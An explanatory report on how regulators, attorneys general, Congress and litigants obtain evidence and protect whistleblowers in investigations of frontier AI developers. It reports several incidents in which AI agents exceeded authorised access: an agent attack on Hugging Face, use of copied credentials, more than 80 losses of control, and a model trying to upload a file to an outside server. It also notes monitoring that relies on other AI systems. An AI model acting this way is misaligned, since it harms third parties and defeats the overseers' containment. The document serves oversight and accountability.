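# Evidence Gathering and Whistleblower Protection in Investigations of AI Developers

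## Why evidence about AI developers is hard to obtain

An investigation of an AI developer tries to establish what the company and its systems did, what its staff knew at the time, and whether anyone broke a law or a promise. The investigators are outsiders, who may be regulators, prosecutors, legislators, people suing the company, or specialists the company has hired. The hardest companies to investigate are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general AI models. The company keeps nearly all the records, and often only an insider knows which ones to ask for. Investigators therefore need whistleblowers, usually employees, who report wrongdoing or danger. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish them for doing so.

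Evidence can be hard to obtain even when the law requires developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires them to report serious ones, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, running code and using websites). According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon in November that Brussels had received reports but that they gave it no overall picture. She said it had learned of some incidents from the press.

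### Where the evidence lies

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs: the stored record of what an AI agent was told, wrote, ran and sent | What the system did, in what order and on whose instructions | The developer; sometimes a business customer that ran the agent. The victim of an intrusion has its own server records |
| Training and evaluation records | What went into a model, what it could do, which dangers turned up in testing | The developer; outside evaluators keep their own results, usually under confidentiality terms |
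| Internal messages | Who knew of a danger, when, and why they went ahead | The developer; individuals, where staff used private phones |
| Board papers | What directors heard and approved | The company, its directors and its lawyers |
| Model versions | Whether a behaviour recurs when someone tests for it | The developer alone, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) |
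| Employees' memories | Spoken decisions, unwritten warnings, where the documents are | Current and former staff, often under confidentiality agreements |

Agent logs, internal messages and the model itself are each weak evidence without the others. An agent log can show that a system copied and used a password, yet not show whether anyone had foreseen this. Internal messages may show that, but an investigator needs the model itself to check whether the behaviour happens again. A developer may update or retire a model before anyone outside the company can examine the version at issue, as Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, a study of lawsuits over AI and other automated systems.

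According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders often lack information that developers have about training data, safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal evaluations. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers in 2024 on what they published. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites average scores of 47% for information about risks, 32% for sources of data, 31% for measures against the risks, and 15% for effects after release. Those scores predate some of the disclosure duties now in force in the EU and California, so they probably understate what companies publish today.

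### Who can compel what

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. In consumer cases it uses the civil investigative demand, a compulsory order for documents, written answers or testimony issued before any lawsuit. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent such demands to both companies in October 2026. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, lets the FTC send one to "any person" who may hold relevant material, including a developer's cloud provider or an outside evaluator. The FTC (2025), in a memo on its own powers, also describes the 6(b) order, which requires a company to file written reports even when the agency has no particular enforcement case in mind.

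The FTC's power to demand evidence has limits. If a recipient refuses a civil investigative demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a recipient may withhold legally privileged material, which can include much of what lawyers write after an incident. The FTC's law-enforcement mandate is also narrow, covering a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory only if someone can connect it with consumer injury, deception or competition.

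State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, have powers comparable to the FTC's under their own statutes, which vary. Forty-two of them joined in a subpoena to OpenAI in June 2026, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026), and Florida's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation, which goes beyond the FTC's civil powers.

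Some states have also passed laws that apply directly to frontier developers, but the regulator's authority often depends on facts it cannot see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this problem for systems that a company uses only in-house. Whether the law covers a system can depend on the computing power used to train it, its capabilities, or its use, but the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closes part of the gap by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require such a filing. Both laws require quarterly confidential summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

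Of all these investigators, the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has the most explicit right to examine a model itself. By May 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the AI Act has let the Office require documentation and any further information needed to demonstrate compliance with the Act's duties on such models, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If that information is insufficient, or if the Office is investigating systemic risks, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*,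 adopted in July, says that access may extend to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that would track its evaluators.

Neither article provides for summoning an employee to testify. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) also reports that the Office is understaffed, citing a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The Office's authority over unreleased models is disputed, and no court has settled the question. Some lawyers hold that the Act covers only models already on the market, while a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said it applies once a model under test gets out and affects the EU market.

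Committees of the US Congress can subpoena documents and make witnesses testify in public under oath, but they cannot rule that a company broke the law. If a recipient refuses to comply with a subpoena, the committee generally needs prosecutors or a court to enforce it.

A private party can compel others to produce evidence only by suing and reaching discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other and from outsiders. In US federal courts, discovery covers material that is relevant to the claim and proportionate to the dispute. To reach discovery, a claimant must make some preliminary showing, often without the records that would support it. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which the claimant cannot justify a request for access without information that only access would supply. Evidence is even harder to get when the defendant bought its AI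 from someone else, because the developer is then not a party to the case and courts protect non-parties more strongly.

Contracted evaluators, the outside specialists whom a developer engages to test its models, cannot compel the developer to provide anything, and their agreement limits what they can see and publish. They may still get the closest look of any outsider, so Bommasani and colleagues want readers to know how long the evaluators had the model, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to disclose. Many companies' terms of service forbid safety testing, so researchers without a contract also risk bans or legal action. Experts whom the EU appoints are in a much stronger position because the provider has to give them access. Before appointing them, the Commission must take account of any contract they had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months.

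### Why the powers often fall short

Evidence about AI developers is hard to obtain mainly because the developers control the records. A developer decides what to log, how long to keep it and when to retire a model, and it usually writes the first account of an incident that an investigator reads. Investigators will struggle to request logs they don't know exist. Companies do have legitimate reasons for secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges intellectual property, competition and model security, and user privacy is another. But a company can claim a trade secret either in good faith or to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which. Developers also may not have read the records they hold. ECO reported Virkkunen as saying that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents have been doing.

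Few outsiders can interpret the records even when they get them. Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers have and their opponents mostly lack. A court could order a company to hand over four of them (models, data, documentation and logs). The other three are expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A regulator that receives the weights of a frontier model can do little with them without a large computing cluster and people who know how to use it.

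The best example Cen and colleagues give comes from criminal trials that relied on DNA analysis software. Prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele, and defendants asked to see its source code. A California court refused in 2015, partly because patents and published articles already described the method. A New Jersey court allowed access in 2021, in a case where the defence could point to a similar program, FST, whose code an earlier court order had opened to audit. The audit found that FST excluded weakly informative parts of the DNA, a design choice that the documentation did not reveal and that turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Courts nonetheless declined to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings that Cen and colleagues examined. Language models differ greatly from DNA programs, but the lesson that documentation can omit important details probably applies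 even more strongly to them, since two nearly identical training procedures can yield models that behave differently. Cen and colleagues do see a way round some refusals. For instance, supervised testing together with good documentation may substitute for access to the code.

Employees could make up for much of this, because they know which records exist and what they mean. But they depend on the company for their pay, a large part of which is often shares that they earn over several years and, if the company is unlisted, can sell only when it permits. Their next employer, quite possibly one of a few rival laboratories, will want a reference from it. Many have also signed confidentiality agreements. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to have risked liability for breaking such an agreement.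 In 2018 he disclosed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed. Legal protection is also limited. Bommasani and colleagues note that US protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and that many cover only reports of unlawful conduct. An employee who reports that a model was released in breach of the company's own safety policy may therefore be unprotected, because the release may not have broken any law.

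### Burdens, standards and presumptions

The law also sets in advance how much evidence is enough and who loses when there is too little. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that has it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A standard of proof sets how convinced the decision-maker has to be. The ordinary civil standard is preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which courts often explain as "highly probable". Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is higher still. A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the decision-maker treats as true until the other side disproves it.

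Suppose a customer leaves a coat at a dry cleaner's and gets it back with a burn. If she sues, she can meet her burden of production with some initial evidence, such as the ticket and a photograph of the coat from the week before. She still has the burden of persuasion, so a judge who finds it equally likely that the burn was already there must rule for the cleaner. Yet the cleaner has the means to know what happened at the press, and she doesn't. Many courts therefore presume that the cleaner was careless once she shows that the coat went in undamaged and came back burnt, and he loses unless he offers another explanation.

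Presumptions differ in strength. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the default in federal civil cases, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. The cleaner would have to offer evidence of another cause, and the customer would then have to convince the judge. Other rules also shift the burden of persuasion, so the cleaner would lose if both explanations were equally likely. Neither kind of presumption helps a claimant whose case never reaches trial. Cen and colleagues found that many of the AI disputes they studied ended in the pre-trial stage, where the parties disputed access.

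Investigations of AI developers involve three separate questions of proof: why an employee was punished, whether the company did wrong, and what a court may infer from missing evidence. Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that her company skipped a safety test, and the company dismisses her a month later. Evidence of the company's motive includes the timing of the dismissal, managers' messages, and the treatment of colleagues with similar records. To determine whether the company skipped the test, and whether it broke a law by doing so, investigators would turn to the evaluation records and the people who ran the tests. The engineer may have been mistaken about the test and still have been dismissed for reporting it, and many whistleblower laws protect a mistaken report if the employee reasonably believed it. The company may also have skipped the test but dismissed her for an unrelated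 reason.

If the evaluation records no longer exist, a court may in some circumstances draw an adverse inference, meaning it concludes that the lost or withheld evidence would have hurt the party responsible. How strong an inference is fair depends on whether the company had a duty to keep the records and how they were lost. Automatic deletion after 30 days, before anyone expected a dispute, supports only a very weak inference, while deletion the day after a subpoena arrived supports a strong one. Even a strong inference would concern the safety test and would not establish why the engineer lost her job.

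## Government demands for documents, data and testimony

Most official investigations of a US company start with a compulsory demand for records. The agency needs a legal basis for the demand, then drafts and serves it. It negotiates with the company's lawyers and goes to court if the talks fail. Testimony under oath usually comes late, once investigators have documents to ask about. Since September 2026 the FTC has taken OpenAI and Anthropic through part of this process, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI.

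### Legal basis

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and section 20 governs the civil investigative demands that the agency uses to look for them. A commissioner must sign each demand under a resolution of the full Commission. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and cite the law that may apply. The FTC can issue one if it has reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant information, even if it has no evidence against the recipient. In November 2023 the Commission passed a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI, so that staff would not need a new vote for each company.

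California's Government Code gives the attorney general a similar power to subpoena records and witnesses. Other states mostly rely on their consumer protection statutes, as Alabama did when it subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026.

The legal basis affects what investigators should ask for. A deception case needs proof of both what a company promised and what it did, so it makes sense that the FTC asked OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents. An agency that asked only about the incidents might learn exactly how an AI agent broke into another company's servers and still have no violation it could pursue.

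### Drafting the request

The FTC doesn't normally publish its demands, but the Alabama Attorney General's Office published its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which is the best public example of a demand about a frontier developer's safety testing. The subpoena is dated 20 August, with a response due on 14 September. Most of its 16 requests are about the attack on Hugging Face.

The drafters had to define an incident they knew only from the outside. Their definition covers every event described in OpenAI's blog post as of 6 August or in Hugging Face's technical timeline as of 19 August, and any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models during July. Because the drafters fixed the dates, OpenAI can't narrow the request by editing its post.

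If a document no longer exists, the subpoena requires OpenAI to name the person responsible for destroying it and give the date, manner and reason. If OpenAI's lawyers withhold a document as privileged, they must list its author, its recipients and the basis of the claim. Someone at OpenAI must then swear that the search was complete, that the company withheld only privileged material, and that nobody concealed or altered anything. This affidavit is the main difference between a subpoena response and a blog post, because the person who signs it risks prosecution if it is knowingly false.

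Alabama's Request 8 requires OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. This is probably the quickest way for an investigator to find witnesses. It also makes OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics, and the request doesn't limit who inside the company may see it. Alabama could have reduced the risk to those people by having OpenAI's outside lawyers collect the names.

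Parts of the subpoena are overbroad. Requests 11 and 12 cover all documents about any other incident in which an OpenAI model used someone's credentials or entered a system without authorisation, with no start date, and the subpoena defines "relating to" to include anything "relevant in any way". Request 7 covers all materials on an unreleased model, which OpenAI could read as including its weights and training code. A company has fair grounds to object to requests like these, and each objection takes time to resolve. But a regulator who doesn't know which logs exist has little choice except to ask broadly. It would help to start by requesting an inventory of the systems that record what agents do, including how long each keeps its records and who runs it, but Alabama's 16 requests don't include one for this.

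The format of the documents can matter as much as the scope of the demand. Alabama wants most documents as page images, which works for emails. But agent logs are structured data, often far too long to read page by page, and investigators would struggle to sort or search them as images. The office made an exception for databases, which OpenAI must supply with their data and functions intact. A developer acting in good faith would produce its logs under that exception.

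### From service to a court order

The FTC Act and the agency's rules set a timetable. The dates below apply if OpenAI and Anthropic received their demands on 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent them, and had no extension, although extensions are common.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The company's lawyers meet FTC staff | 14 days after receipt | 28 October |
| The company petitions the FTC to limit or quash the demand | 20 days after service, or before the response is due if that is sooner | 3 November |
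| The FTC rules on the petition | 40 days after filing | 13 December |
| The FTC asks a federal court to order compliance | None | None |

The meeting matters most in practice. A company can't petition on a point it didn't raise there, so its lawyers have to bring all their objections. The two sides usually negotiate the scope, agreeing on whose files the company will search, over what period, with which search terms, and in what order it will hand over material. Search terms work better for emails than for agent logs. An agent that copies a password may never write "breach" or "unauthorised", so a keyword search of its log could miss the event. Investigators would do better to start by asking for every outgoing connection in a given period.

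If bargaining fails, the company can petition, but the commissioners who decide it belong to the body that authorised the demand, and they rarely grant petitions. Petitions also go on the public record, a drawback for a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet, especially one preparing to sell shares.

Section 20 imposes no automatic fine on a recipient that refuses a demand. The recipient risks contempt only if it disobeys a court order to comply, and the standard for granting one is easy to meet. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), judges ask whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably definite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A company with weak objections will probably lose, but it may gain months, during which models change and staff leave.

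California has no equivalent petition stage for the attorney general's subpoenas. A company that objects can refuse to comply and make its case when the attorney general asks a superior court to enforce the subpoena. If the judge orders the company to comply and it still refuses, it is in contempt. The ordinary fine is at most $1,000 per act, but a judge can also jail a person who is able to comply until they do.

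Companies can also frustrate a demand with a document dump, handing over an enormous mass of material in no useful order and leaving the agency to find the few pages that matter. Alabama tried to prevent this by requiring OpenAI to label each document with the request it answers and to supply dozens of details about each file, such as its author, its original location and when someone last changed it. This information isn't enough for agent logs, because a developer's engineers read them with internal tools and know what each abbreviation means. An agency that receives only the raw files may be unable to make sense of them, so it should also ask for the tools, any timelines that staff prepared after the incident, and time with the engineer who built the logging system.

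### Testimony, and the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

In an investigation, FTC staff question witnesses under oath, with a lawyer present and a full transcript. The agency can name a person, or it can list subjects and have the company choose someone to speak for it. A named engineer can describe what she saw and whom she warned, while a company representative has usually spent days preparing with lawyers and may know the events only from documents. However, the company will find it harder to disown its representative's answers later. Individuals, unlike companies, have the right to refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and a lawyer for an OpenAI employee might well advise silence while Florida's criminal investigation of the company is open.

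The FTC made its investigation public on 30 September 2026. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), a senior official described it to Reuters as an industry-wide inquiry that covered OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents with their agents. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported the demands of 14 October, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had sent them. The other details of the demands come from one unnamed person who spoke to Axios, Curi's outlet. According to that person's account, relayed in Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards,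 marketing materials, and privacy policies. The person also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", and none of the reports carried a statement from Anthropic.

On 26 October, the FTC required Anthropic executives to testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed this and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. As of 4 November, Infobae reported, the agency had not named the Anthropic executives, set a date for their testimony or taken legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

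Anthropic filed to list its shares on the same day and warned investors that the FTC's investigation could bring substantial costs and force changes to the design of its models. Securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in such a filing, so the filing gives investigators another account of the company's risks to compare with its internal records. Companies tend to write these warnings in general terms, which limits their value as evidence.

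An FTC demand to METR would help mainly because METR's records are separate from the developers'. If METR kept copies of logs that a company showed it, the FTC could check whether the company's own production is complete. A confidentiality clause would not normally excuse METR from answering. However, developers may show evaluators less if they expect everything to reach a regulator, and there is no good evidence yet on how much less.

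FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has already taken a position on the disputed question of whether the AI systems acted on their own. He told Reuters in September that reviews of the records showed they had followed instructions, according to Infobae. If he is right, investigators should concentrate on who wrote the instructions and why; otherwise, they should look harder at monitoring and containment. The demands are broad enough to test his claim if staff treat it as an open question.

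### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, although some later reports date the subpoena to October. In the California Department of Justice press release *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he described a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and asked anyone with information to come forward. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information about the incident and the steps it had taken since, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

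On 16 November, about seven weeks later, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, that the testing is a public nuisance, and that the company obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

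OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the dispute.

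The thin response is weaker evidence of obstruction than it looks, because seven weeks is short for a large production and companies often deliver in stages. A judge would want to see the letters between the two sides, which should show what the state agreed to wait for and what OpenAI refused.

NPR reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's staff that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state relied on the company for this figure and did not derive it from logs. It was higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than the number of incidents outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

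Reporters who covered the complaint did not say whether OpenAI gave the number in a sworn answer, a letter or a meeting, or which side chose the words "lost control". That phrase could cover an intrusion into someone else's servers, or an agent that ignored an instruction to stop and did no harm. Bonta has used the number more loosely than the reported admission allows. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office calling it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". In the replies that NPR and Boone quoted, Pusateri neither confirmed nor disputed the figure.

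Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these episodes, The Vanguard USA reported. If true, this is harder to excuse than slow document production, because a company that can count more than 80 episodes presumably has a list of them and could hand it over long before it finished searching its emails. The state needs a sworn entry for each episode giving the date, the model, what the agent reached, whether it left OpenAI's network, who noticed and how long that took.

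The figure also can't show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors. Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Until investigators ask every developer the same question, with the same definition of losing control, a high count may reflect better monitoring or a franker answer. Other developers also have a reason to be vague if the company that gives a number is sued over it.

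### What the penalties add up to

California's Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and the state wants that amount from each defendant. Suppose a court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 for each defendant, or $400,000 for both.

That amount would be very small for a large developer. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 seeks up to $10,000 per violation under Florida law (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Even at that rate, 80 episodes would come to $800,000 for each defendant.

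The total depends much more on what a court counts as a violation. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent counted as a violation, the maximum for that incident would be $1.75 million for each defendant. Bonta also alleges deception, and in deception cases California courts have counted how many times misleading material reached people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case over surgical mesh marketing, an appeal court upheld about $302 million at $1,250 a violation, which implies roughly 240,000 violations. If a court found that a misleading safety claim by OpenAI had reached a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Nobody should expect that sum, because judges have wide discretion and must weigh the seriousness of the conduct and the defendant's assets. But because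 the count could depend on how many people saw a claim, the state should request readership figures for OpenAI's safety pages as well as its agent logs.

An injunction could matter more than any of these amounts, because a judge can order a company to change how it tests models or to stop some testing altogether. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately, and risks contempt. An injunction can also produce evidence, because an outside overseer with court-ordered access could see incidents as they happen, when the records are still complete, instead of requesting records months later. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California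 subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

### Letters, joint subpoenas and the suit by eight states

Several other states began by writing to OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that pressed the company for transparency after the Hugging Face attack. A letter is quick and takes little work, but it compels nothing. The company decides which questions to answer, nobody swears to the answers, and officials may put off a subpoena while they wait. It's better to set a date for the next step when sending the letter. Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation and subpoena on 21 August, within weeks of the attack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam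 Altman* (2026).

Joint subpoenas let states share the work. According to Lyn, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June about advertising, user retention, health data, minors and older people, and model sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them). On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Boone reported that they allege ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

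That suit covers much of the same ground as the June subpoena, so any documents obtained through the subpoena may well have informed it, though OpenAI's replies are not public. The suit has little to do with agents escaping from tests. The two subjects should be kept separate when comparing the state cases, because evidence about whether ChatGPT hurt anyone, such as records of chats with teenagers, can't show whether OpenAI contained its agents, or vice versa.

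### Requests and fines under the EU AI Act

The European Commission can directly fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model for responding improperly to a request for information. When it makes a request under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines in Article 101. Those fines apply when a provider intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses the access required for a model evaluation under Article 92. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for a misleading answer, and the Commission would not need to prove that a model had hurt anyone.

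The Commission has a stronger threat than the FTC because it can fine a company without first winning a court order and then proving contempt, although the company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. But it can demand information from fewer parties, since Article 91 covers only the provider, not outsiders such as METR. The Commission also cannot summon employees, so it relies on the provider's lawyers to assemble the answer, and an omission is hard to prove without an outside source to check the answer against.

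In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must give the Commission facts but need not admit that it broke the law. The same principle would probably apply to AI providers, so the wording of a question matters. A lawyer could object that "How often did you lose control of your agents?" calls for an admission. "List every occasion on which an agent connected to a system outside the test environment without authorisation" is closer to a request for facts, and the answer would be more useful.

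The Commission opened its first investigation under these powers in 2026, into Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, ECO reported that the Commission was going back to both companies with further questions. Repeated questioning is normal in a complex inquiry, but it can also let a company supply information a little at a time unless the Commission is willing to fine it for incomplete answers.

### Evidence in another country

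A US company can't avoid a demand from US investigators by storing its records abroad. Alabama's subpoena, for example, covers everything in OpenAI's possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored. Records held by foreign developers are harder to get. The Vanguard USA reported that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said in October that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. An American agency seeking Alibaba's own records of the incident would face China's Data Security Law, which forbids organisations to give foreign law enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval, so it would have to work mainly from Cohere's records.

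Governments outside the US face the same problem with American developers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK. Australia can examine its own servers, which should show what an agent took, but the agent's instructions and any warnings that staff received are in OpenAI's records in California.

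### Legislative inquiries

A legislature can investigate without suspecting anyone of breaking a law, so it is well suited to asking about practices that are legal but dangerous. According to Johnson, for example, METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written prompts to restrain them. This is useful evidence about the industry from an outsider with no product to defend, but it wouldn't establish what any one company did on a given day.

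Congress is likely to ask AI companies for much more information in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party and its allies plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey joked on 3 November about the large number of subpoenas to come. It is less clear who would issue them. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. If several committees sent overlapping demands, companies would have an easy excuse for delay.

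Congressional committees have long claimed the right to reject attorney-client privilege, although they often respect it in practice. This gives them an advantage over agencies and courts, because much of a company's analysis passes through its lawyers after a serious incident. Their enforcement is weaker, though. Refusing a congressional subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the Trump administration has resisted calls to slow AI development. The Senate can, on its own, ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company, so a Senate committee may be better placed than a House committee to issue a contested demand.

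The purpose of an inquiry also matters. The Supreme Court held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress has no power to expose people merely for the sake of exposure, and Markey was replying to a suggestion of "televised trials" of technology executives. A joke on social media won't invalidate a subpoena, but a committee that ties each request to a possible law, such as mandatory incident reporting, will be in a much better position if a company contests the subpoena.

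Hearings often produce poor evidence because of how committees run them. Members usually have about five minutes each, and witnesses can put off a question by promising a written answer, which is often an unsworn letter from the company's lawyers. Committees get better evidence when staff first question witnesses privately, for hours and on the record, with the documents in front of them. Committees outside the United States may not be able to get the right witness. An Australian committee can summon people in Australia, but it has little power to compel an engineer in San Francisco, and a developer's local staff may know almost nothing about how the company tests its models.

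## Discovery in lawsuits and the loss of records

A private litigant can demand evidence on anything relevant to the dispute, including subjects that no regulator has a mandate to investigate. This is expensive. By July 2026 The New York Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that a dozen of these cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide without a trial whether the copying was "fair use", an exception in US copyright law. A magistrate judge, Ona Wang, handles most of the disputes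 over evidence, many of which concern OpenAI's logs of ChatGPT conversations. These disputes are a good guide to how a lawsuit over an AI agent's logs would go.

### Reaching discovery

A defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they make a violation plausible. A suspicion that the company's logs would reveal something isn't enough. Discovery doesn't always wait for this ruling. The Times sent OpenAI its first document requests in February 2024, more than a year before Judge Stein let its main claims go ahead. In securities fraud cases, however, a federal statute normally pauses discovery until the judge has ruled.

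The Times could make its claim plausible without OpenAI's records because anyone can use ChatGPT. The examples attached to its complaint showed ChatGPT reproducing Times articles. But discovery applies to both sides. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Wang for the prompts behind those examples and for testimony from the consultant who worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

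Someone harmed during a developer's internal test can't rerun the test, so their best starting evidence is probably their own server records. Chatbot users are often bound by terms of service that require arbitration, a private process with much less discovery than a lawsuit. OpenAI's terms for US consumers require it unless the user opts out. A newspaper or a hacked company that never accepted the terms can go to court.

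### What a litigant can demand

Litigants can request documents, send written questions that the other side must answer under oath, and take depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. In federal court, each side may take up to ten depositions of up to seven hours each unless the judge allows more. As in an FTC investigation, a company must send a representative to testify on subjects the other side lists.

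The publishers used this rule to question Vincent Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to speak about its searches for copied text. Wang found that his lawyers' objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning in January 2026. She ordered a second deposition, which took place in April. The publishers already had a judge who knew the dispute, while an agency with an evasive witness would first have to bring a court case.

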